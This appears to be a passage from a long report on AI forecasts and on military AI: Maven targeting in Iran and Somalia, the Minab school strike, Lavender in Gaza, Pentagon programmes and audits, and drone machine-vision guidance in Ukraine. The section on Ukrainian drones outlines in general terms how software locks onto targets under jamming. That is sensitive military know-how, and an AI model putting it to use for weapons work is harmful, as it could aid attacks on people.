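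Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an earlier interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, gives one reason to expect a long transition. The Industrial Revolution required farming, transport, law, finance and cities to change at about the same time, as well as extra horsepower. Very capable AI would likewise be only one part of an economic transformation.

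### How past forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen within six months generally took six to 18 months.

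| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
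| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two measures were higher than most people's, but he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw the advance in mathematics. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

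These errors are correlated. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did the same would have been too low on most of these questions, so the errors in the table may be one mistake counted several times. A group that always predicts rapid progress will also look accurate when progress speeds up, even if its reasoning is unsound.

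Optimistic forecasts about work have been less accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, had settled five by September, and only one had come true: that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four failures concerned jobs: that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the most publicized predictions and counts a late success as a miss, so its 20% success rate is not a fair average. Still, the pattern suggests that forecasters can be right about what models can do but much too early in predicting how employers will use them.

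The accuracy of *AI 2027* depends partly on how its predictions are scored. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, or 75% when averaged over individual predictions instead of categories. By July their preferred figure had risen to about 75%, and Todd cites a later estimate of 70% to 90%. The scenario was too cautious about revenue. It predicted $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year.

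### Interests and definitions

Company leaders have a reason to predict success, since their firms depend on investors who believe in it. They also see unreleased models, which may be why they did fairly well in Todd's comparison. Readers can allow for the bias by adding time to the leaders' predicted dates. If Hassabis's two to three years slipped by the same proportion as the six-month forecasts, the wait would be two to nine years, although there is no evidence that longer forecasts slip by that proportion.

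People who doubt that scale is enough can have interests too. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion, and investors have more reason to back a small research company if large data centres are not enough. Most of AAAI's respondents worked in universities, which do not build the leading models. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* quotes remarks from *New Scientist* in which Stuart Russell, a member of the AAAI panel, criticised the vast investment in scaling. These interests are a reason to judge arguments more on their merits than by who makes them, though they do not make anyone's argument wrong.

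Clearer definitions would remove some of the disagreement, as the gap between 2047 and 2116 suggests, but not all of it. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They also note that too few of the field's forecasts have been resolved to show whose probabilities to trust. Predictions for specific years will help. For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence.

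## AI-assisted targeting in Iran, Somalia and Gaza

Armed forces already use narrow AI systems to find and rank targets. The United States did this on a very large scale in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The results help test the claim that AI gives armies an advantage, but they are less direct evidence on whether more data and larger data centres are enough for general AI, because much of the software was older than large language models.

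### How the Maven Smart System works

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to help analysts search drone video. Google worked on it first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, a map-based program that combines information from many sources and helps officers plan strikes. By May 2025 the system had more than 20,000 users, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a research institute in Washington.

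The process starts with data from drones, satellites, radar and intercepted communications. In 2024 Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Computer-vision models search the video for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one. The program shows these detections and the positions of friendly forces on one map. An officer checks the model's label and selects a target. An algorithm then uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The officer picks one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

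Commanders can also ask for a list of one kind of target, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. After a strike, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

Many people besides the officer at the screen take part in targeting. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the usual steps, following an account by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with a "no strike" list of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets with weapons, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff use the plan to write orders for each unit. Pentagon policy still requires a person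 to select every target. Maven shortens several of these steps, but all of them depend on what the database contains.

Language models were a late addition to this system. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks, where Anthropic was the first leading AI company to operate. Claude lets officers ask questions in ordinary English, summarises documents and looks for patterns across thousands of detections. According to an anonymous official in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, cited by CSIS, computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and language models added a fivefold increase. The Pentagon moved to replace Claude in 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

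Accounts differ on whether Claude proposes targets. Defense One describes it as an add-on that connects other parts of Maven and makes them easier to use but doesn't directly recommend targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Both descriptions may fit the same events, since an officer could ask Claude for a list of targets that other models and databases had supplied.

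### What officials promised

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". According to Klare, the military reasoning is that if American forces can find new targets as fast as they destroy old ones, Iran has no time to rebuild.

Supporters also expect better decisions, because officers no longer have to collect the data by hand. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that one program had replaced eight or nine. Drew Cukor, who helped to found Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. In a ten-hour day, that leaves 18 minutes for analysis. If software cut data collection to five hours, analysts could spend about 17 times as long examining the same targets. Their commander decides whether to use the saved time to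 check each target more carefully or to strike more targets.

The best-known measure of Maven's benefits comes from exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024. About 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with more than 2,000 staff. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions without losing rigour. The exercises support the claim about speed much better than the claim about rigour, because matching an earlier cell's output in training is weak evidence of how many mistakes officers would make in a war.

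Maven's computer vision made many mistakes in earlier tests. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 showing that Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer models may well do better, but at those rates people needed to check the system's labels, however quickly it produced them.

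### Iran: more targets, but no victory

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. The usual figure for the opening weeks is 13,000, but sources disagree about what it covers. Klare cites a White House statement of 8 April that American forces alone had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a *Newsweek* analysis (O'Connor, 2026), gives 13,000 after one month for the joint campaign with Israel. Hudson's commentary gives 13,500 American strikes, almost all supported by Maven.

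The White House figure comes to about 340 targets a day, and O'Connor's to about 430. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, the defence analyst Arquilla (2026) puts the average at around 500 in the opening weeks. Spread over 24 hours, 500 targets leave 2.9 minutes for each, and the first day's 1,000 targets leave 1.4 minutes. Arquilla adds that the US Air Force aims to reach 1,000 targets an hour with its "Dragon" initiative, which would leave 3.6 seconds for each.

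This calculation gives the interval between targets, not the time spent on each, because many people can review targets at once. If 2,000 people each worked a 12-hour day on 500 targets, each target would get 48 hours of staff time. With 20 people, it would get 29 minutes. These staff numbers come from the exercise, and the numbers for Iran may have been very different. Planners had also chosen many targets before the war began. Still, an army that replaces 99% of its targeting staff with software has far less human attention to give each target, even if the remaining staff no longer waste time collecting data.

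The campaign did not produce a decisive result. The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son replaced him. In late November, nearly nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, where traffic had almost stopped. O'Connor also cites an Axios report that Cooper told Washington in July that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted".

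Iran went on fighting after the target list was exhausted, so either American forces couldn't find its remaining weapons or it could fight on without the sites they had destroyed. In either case, software that works through known targets faster adds little. Camouflage can also limit such software. In an Air Force Times report on Ukrainian drone companies, an interviewee named Matviyuk said that automatic targeting found less than half of the targets because the rest were camouflaged.

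Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told *Newsweek* that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Joshi similarly saw "operational excellence" in the campaign, but no "causal mechanism" connecting the targets to the war's aims.

Maven arguably did its job. Former officials told *Newsweek* that the systems largely performed as programmed, and choosing the aims of a war is not a task for targeting software. The United States had also fought long wars in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq with overwhelming firepower and no decisive victory, so the problem is older than AI. The campaign might have gone worse without Maven. This is a reasonable defence of the software, but making it means abandoning the larger promise that faster targeting brings victory. Nobody can measure Maven's contribution to the outcome without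 a comparable war fought without it. The measured gain was a tenfold increase in the number of targets struck per day, which is a process measure, and the war remained unresolved.

### The school in Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning of the war, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Most of the dead were children. Sources put the death toll at about 150 to 180. Arquilla gives 150, including 120 children, and O'Connor gives 156. A United Nations mission reported 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 in March, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported about 180 in May.

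The school building had once been part of a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that a fence separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016, and that the school had its own entrance.

On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that military investigators had provisionally found the United States responsible for the school strike. Officers at Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). Klare notes that officials told the *Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they called "human error in wartime". Central Command declined to tell reporters whether AI had played any part.

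A week later, Albergotti (2026) argued this view more fully on the news site Semafor, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Former officers said the compound would have been a "deliberate" target, one that planners choose in advance, and probably came from a list built up over decades. The military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argued that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, because comparing old and new satellite images would have shown the new walls and entrance, and an internet search would have turned up the school.

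Defense One drew the opposite lesson that month, arguing that Maven had let officers select targets faster than they could check them. But it inferred this from the fact that nobody had caught the error. The database entry was already wrong before the war, and a slower process would have helped only if someone had used the extra time to look at a recent picture.

In June Bloomberg reported how the error had gone uncorrected, in a story that the *Los Angeles Times* also ran and The Decoder summarises. An analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The main database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years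 behind schedule.

Commanders can also request an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. In July CNN reported that officials had ignored warnings about old intelligence. Analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

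In September, Bloomberg published the first report that investigators themselves had criticised the use of AI. Citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, it listed four contributing causes: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises these findings, but its headline names only AI as a cause. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. In October, retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. Lawmakers say the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April, according to Egypt Independent. The Pentagon had still not published its findings in late November.

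The accounts from March and September can both be largely right. If Maven took the site from the target database, its recommendation repeated the database's mistake. Old data would then explain how the school became a target, and overreliance on AI would help to explain why nobody removed it. The evidence for the role of old data is stronger, because several news organisations confirmed it through their own sources. The claim of overreliance rests mainly on Bloomberg's account of an unpublished review. Petraeus's point is compatible with that claim, since automation bias could have affected the person who made the final decision.

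Both sides can also cite the case in arguing about what should happen next. Central Command has tightened its procedures and now uses AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. A program that compared each target with recent images and public maps could have flagged the school for a person to examine. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told *Newsweek* that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. He warned that AI that only copies existing tasks can speed up the errors that come from unchallenged assumptions.

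The number of mistakes depends on the number of strikes as well as the error rate. If one target in a thousand is wrong, a campaign against 13,000 targets will include about 13 mistakes. Software that halved the error rate but let an army strike ten times as many targets would cause five times as many mistakes. Arquilla reports that air strikes hit nearly two dozen other schools and ten hospitals in the following weeks, and blames the pace of the campaign. The number of schools and hospitals hit is consistent with that explanation, but it doesn't show how planners chose each site or whether AI was involved.

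### Somalia before and after Maven

Somalia allows a rare comparison of strikes before and after Maven's arrival. Maven reached Baledogle airbase in December 2017, according to Manson's book, which is the starting point for Shabibi's investigation in *Maven's dawn* (2026). Airwars, which records civilian harm, had tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives Airwars' counts for the two years before and after Maven's arrival, taken from The Intercept. The deaths per strike and the ratios in the table are calculated from those counts.

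| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19 of the 54 additional deaths.

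The rise in harm per strike could also be partly chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying risk had stayed the same and strikes were independent, a difference of that size would still appear roughly one time in four. The number of strikes rose far too much for chance to be a likely explanation.

Maven was one of several changes. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, American forces there had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also made more use of private contractors. Even without new software, looser rules would be expected to produce more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike.

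Maven may have contributed too, since its purpose was to find more targets and speed up strikes. The two causes may have worked together, if looser rules let officers act on detections they would previously have had to investigate further. To separate their effects, researchers would need to compare strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

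In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, The Intercept's version of the investigation, Shabibi (2026) concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they do not show that Maven increased harm, which the headline might lead readers to assume, and the other factors are acknowledged in the investigation. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Somali figures do not support that statement.

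Early versions of Maven were also poor at recognising objects. Manson reports that their accuracy was below 30%, and sometimes below 10%, in unfamiliar terrain with uncertain conditions. They may have done better in Somalia, because the developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone video recorded there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts.

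A raid in Syria in October 2019 shows why correct detection is not enough. While American special forces attacked the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor, later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, but the decision to treat it as a threat was wrong.

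In early 2024 Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets of some other strikes, in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, this was the first such public statement about individual strikes. Local reports said the strikes killed up to three civilians, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty.

### Lavender and Habsora in Gaza

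Israel's army has used a system called Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", to recommend buildings and other structures in Gaza as targets, and another system to identify people. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that its new machine had produced 100 a day during the May 2021 war. The army has described Habsora as a way to produce targets quickly while improving the quality of the intelligence.

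The most detailed account of the other system is *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for *+972 Magazine*. It relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023. They said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, using mass surveillance data to compare them with known members. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people.

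According to these officers, the army approved wide use of the list after a manual check of several hundred names suggested that about 90% were correct. They said they often spent around 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that speed, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 names did not belong on it. The real number could be higher, because the check depends on who counts as a member. One source said the developers had trained the system on examples of Hamas members that included civil defence workers.

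The Israeli army disputes this description. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

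Part of this disagreement is about what to call the software, since a database can also hold scores that a program has calculated. The more important part is about the human check, where both accounts could be accurate because the army describes what its rules require and Abraham's sources describe what they say they did. Records of how long officers spent on each name, and how often they rejected one, would largely settle this second question, but the army has not published them.

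Arquilla links the AI-guided bombing to the deaths of tens of thousands of innocent people in Gaza and argues that officers deferred to the software. As in Somalia, however, the rules for strikes were a separate cause. Abraham's sources said that early in the war the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking militant. A limit of that kind would have allowed strikes that killed many more civilians than militants even if every name on the target list had been correct. Software that combines many sources may pick the right person more often, and the army's supporters can argue that better intelligence makes strikes more precise.

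## Audits, trials and missed deadlines in other defence AI programmes

Outsiders can check little of what armies say about their targeting software. Audits, published plans and staged experiments, which cover many other uses of military AI, are easier to examine. Most of the detailed records are American, apart from reports on drones in Ukraine.

### A strategy built on speed

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". His memorandum, the AI Acceleration Strategy (Department of War, 2026), says commercial models are improving so fast that the armed forces cannot rely on ones that are months or years old. Hegseth therefore told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads AI work at the Pentagon (now called the Department of War), to arrange with suppliers for new models to reach users within 30 days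 of public release. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive testing and certification requirements that are not set by law. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) welcomed the removal of old barriers but criticised the 30-day rule. Older military AI did one task and stayed fixed, so a single test before deployment could be enough. Generative models do many tasks and change constantly, and they can present a wrong answer as a polished recommendation with precise coordinates. If nobody has had time to find out where a model fails, officers may trust it too much or stop using it after a few bad experiences. In May the Pentagon raised the number of AI developers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry found no matching increase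 in the staff and facilities for evaluating these developers' models.

Longer testing would also leave the force using an older model in the meantime. The disadvantage looks modest on average. The best score on Epoch's index rises by about 14 points a year, so two more months of testing would leave the armed forces about 2.3 points further behind. The delay would matter more after a release with a sudden new ability that an opponent could use at once, such as finding weaknesses in software. Suppliers could shorten the delay by giving military testers access before the public release.

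The Pentagon also plans to have its own data centres. Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, described a plan for three sizes to Congress in May. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) said the largest, with at least 100 megawatts each, would train "the largest, most complex foundational AI models" on secret data. A 100-megawatt centre would have about a tenth of the capacity of Amazon's site in Indiana. It could adapt a commercial model to military data but would be far too small to compete with the leading developers in training new ones.

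### Seven projects and a July deadline

Hegseth's memorandum set up seven "pace-setting projects". Swarm Forge tests new ways of fighting with AI, including drone swarms, and Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Agent Network develops AI agents that help commanders plan and run battles. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn technical intelligence about enemy equipment into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant concerns deterrence. GenAI.mil gives commercial models to the department's three million staff, while Enterprise Agents automates office work. The military users who would take over each project had to demonstrate it within six months, by 9 July.

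Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed this deadline and made no statement about the projects' status. Other records suggest a more mixed result. In early June the CDAO chose 25 companies from 133 applicants for a Swarm Forge trial with trained military operators. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) gave the trial dates as 22 to 26 June, so Swarm Forge probably met the deadline if the trial went ahead as planned. GenAI.mil was in wide use by May.

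The evidence for Agent Network is weaker. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the Pentagon announced the launch on 25 June. The agents are supposed to scan intelligence continuously and give commanders options within seconds, without selecting or striking targets themselves. But a launch doesn't show that they can do this, and the word "launch" has been used loosely. Six weeks earlier, Stanley had told Congress that his office had already launched all seven projects.

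No later public account of the seven demonstrations appears to exist. Some may have taken place in secret, since the projects report monthly to senior officials and Hegseth put other initiatives in classified annexes. Kane and Chaudhry's criticism is therefore strongest as a complaint about missing evidence. The public still cannot tell whether faster procurement produced anything useful, which the demonstrations were supposed to show.

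The figures Stanley did publish mostly describe use. GenAI.mil had more than 1.2 million users in May, equal to about 40% of the department's staff, and they had deployed over 60,000 AI agents. The department had trained a little over 30,000 people, or one for every 40 users. These figures show that staff want the tools, but don't measure how much of the resulting work was correct or what people did with the time they saved.

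### The audit of responsible AI

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon's safeguards over the same period. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, covers "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI systems lawful, safe and trustworthy. In 2022 the Pentagon divided this work into 64 lines of effort, such as developing testing tools and appointing people to lead it in each military service.

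EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 were unfinished by April 2026. The central office responsible for the plan had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest while the CDAO was being restructured. The council that coordinates the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In that time, officials from four parts of the department ran into problems that they thought collaboration could have helped with. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage.

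The department leaves most of the work on safeguards to the services and agencies that use the systems, so a small central office does not necessarily mean weak safeguards. GAO therefore surveyed ten of these services and agencies about one AI system each, including systems for automatic target recognition. Nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to do so. But four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment. Monitoring matters because a system that passed its tests can fail when the enemy changes equipment or camouflage, a typical case of distribution shift.

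Secrecy and reliance on outside suppliers make AI models harder to check. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps had no Responsible AI tools on its classified network, and that the Air Force could not see enough of the data and algorithms behind its suppliers' models. As a result, an officer may know that a model made a mistake but be unable to find out why.

The audit covered fewer than 3% of the 378 uses of AI that the department knew of in February, and GAO warned that the results could not be generalised to the rest. The ten organisations answered in the summer of 2025, before Hegseth's strategy. The main limitation is that GAO asked about rules, staff and procedures but did not measure whether the systems found targets correctly or helped win battles. The audit can therefore show that a safeguard was missing, but not how much harm resulted.

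### Replicator

Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, announced the Replicator programme in August 2023. She wanted to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous drones and boats within 18 to 24 months, to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. By the final deadline in August 2025, the Pentagon had reportedly fielded hundreds.

Several problems contributed. Some of the chosen systems were unreliable, and others were too expensive or too slow to build in large numbers. The Pentagon also struggled to find software to make drones from different companies work together. The budget was about $1 billion over two years, which allowed an average of at most $500,000 per drone for 2,000 drones, the fewest that "multiple thousands" could mean. According to Stanley, Ukraine produces millions of drones a year, many for less than $1,000. Those drones are much simpler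 and have a shorter range than most of what Replicator bought.

Only the software problem is mainly about AI. A better model might have helped a mixed group of drones share what they saw and divide up targets, but it would not have made a boat's steering more reliable or a factory faster. Supporters of Replicator can point out that fielding hundreds of drones in two years was quick for the Pentagon, which usually takes many years to field a new weapon, but the programme still clearly failed to meet its own target.

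The Pentagon has since moved the work to a new organisation, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, and started other programmes. Under one of them, Drone Dominance, it plans to buy about 60,000 small drones after a second competition between manufacturers (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). Hegseth also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring scattered drone efforts together. The command is due to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), more than two years after Replicator's deadline.

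### Drones with machine vision in Ukraine

Ukraine provides the most evidence on small attack drones in combat. A pilot normally flies one by watching video from its camera over a radio link. Russian jammers break the link, often in the last few hundred metres before the target, where the drone is flying low. Machine vision can let the drone finish its attack without the pilot. The pilot marks the target on the screen while the link still works, and the software then finds the same patch of pixels in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre.

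The best-known estimate of the benefit comes from Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who wrote in 2025 that autonomous guidance raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%, and that units would then need one or two drones for each target instead of eight or nine. The two claims are consistent. If each drone succeeds with probability p, a successful attack takes 1/p drones on average, which is 5 to 10 drones at the lower rates and fewer than 1.5 at the higher ones.

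If the estimate is right, guidance easily pays for itself. For example, if a drone costs $500 and a guidance module adds $100, raising the success rate from 15% to 75% cuts the cost per hit from about $3,300 to $800. The module would break even at a success rate of 18%.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the success rate of ordinary drones, however, and other accounts put that rate higher. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research body, estimated in early 2025 that 20% to 40% of Ukraine's piloted attack drones reached their targets. Jakub Jajcay, a foreign volunteer in a Ukrainian drone team, reported that 43% of its flights hit the target. When he also counted the missions that the team refused because of weather, faults or jamming, the figure fell to 20% to 30%. A success rate of 75% is five times 15% but less than twice 43%.

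The estimates for guided drones have the same problem. Units may save them for clear days and visible targets, which would raise the success rate even if the software didn't help. Nobody has published a comparison of similar crews attacking similar targets on the same days, with and without machine vision.

The technique also solves only part of the jamming problem, since the pilot needs a working link until the software has locked on. Fog, snow and darkness can blind a cheap camera whether a pilot or software is steering. Camouflage is an even harder problem for software that must find its own target, as Ukrainian drone companies have found. Many units have turned instead to drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. The cable limits range and can snag, but it keeps a human pilot in control until impact. The most useful AI in these drones is narrow and small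 enough to run on a cheap chip, so its success or failure shows little about what larger general models could do.

### Target recognition, planning and flight

In November 2026 Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in US Army intelligence, said automated target recognition had "really earned its place in our ecosystem". He said models now learn in a fraction of the time what used to take analysts days or months, which has removed "a huge burden" from analysts. But he also said suppliers had repeatedly overpromised on automated analysis, which "doesn't exist today". *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Damchik still finds AI useful for research and searching data.

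As with mathematics and business strategy, the two tasks differ in how easy their answers are to check. An expert can tell whether a picture shows a tank, but an analyst who judges whether a rival government is preparing for war may wait years to learn whether the judgement was right. Damchik's remarks are one official's opinion, and he gave no error rates, but they suggest that general models in 2026 had not yet automated the part of intelligence work that depends most on judgement.

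The US Air Force has run a rarer test, comparing AI with human planners on the same kind of problem. In one 2025 experiment, people took about 16 minutes to produce three possible plans, while a program took about 8 seconds to produce ten, making it roughly 400 times faster per plan. But Robert Claude, the general who described the results, said that not all of the program's plans were workable. If an officer needed five minutes to check each one, checking all ten would take 50 minutes, about three times as long as the human planners took to write theirs.

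The next experiment dealt better with that problem. The Air Force reported that 97% of the best program's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human planners' options. It also reported that the software worked up to 90% faster than the planners, who took around 19 minutes. This is the strongest result for AI in this section because the experiment compared software with humans on both quality and speed. However, comparing the best of several programs with ordinary human results favours the software. The planners also worked on set problems in an exercise, with no enemy trying to mislead them.

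In November 2026, uncrewed combat aircraft using Shield AI's Hivemind software flew in formation for the first time and carried out manoeuvres against aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). The flight showed that the software can control several real aircraft together, which simulations alone could not establish. It did not show how the aircraft would perform in combat.

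Stanley attributes less of military AI's success to the model than Hegseth's strategy does. He told Congress that the world's best computer-vision models "mean nothing inside a broken workflow" of slides, separate systems and eight disconnected screens. He said Project Maven improved when engineers worked beside the analysts and built the software around the analysts' decisions. Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, similarly told the November meeting that AI should assist people rather than replace them.

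### Secrecy and missing comparisons

Stanley also told Congress that AI-enabled warfare had been shown to work and that the question now was how to extend it to more than three million users. His evidence was mostly about speed. He said Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting times "from days into seconds", and later that the time to synchronise targeting in the Middle East had fallen "from weeks to hours". Going from one day to ten seconds is a more than 8,000-fold cut, while going from one week to one hour is a 168-fold cut. The two claims may describe different steps, but he did not say which steps or how they were timed.

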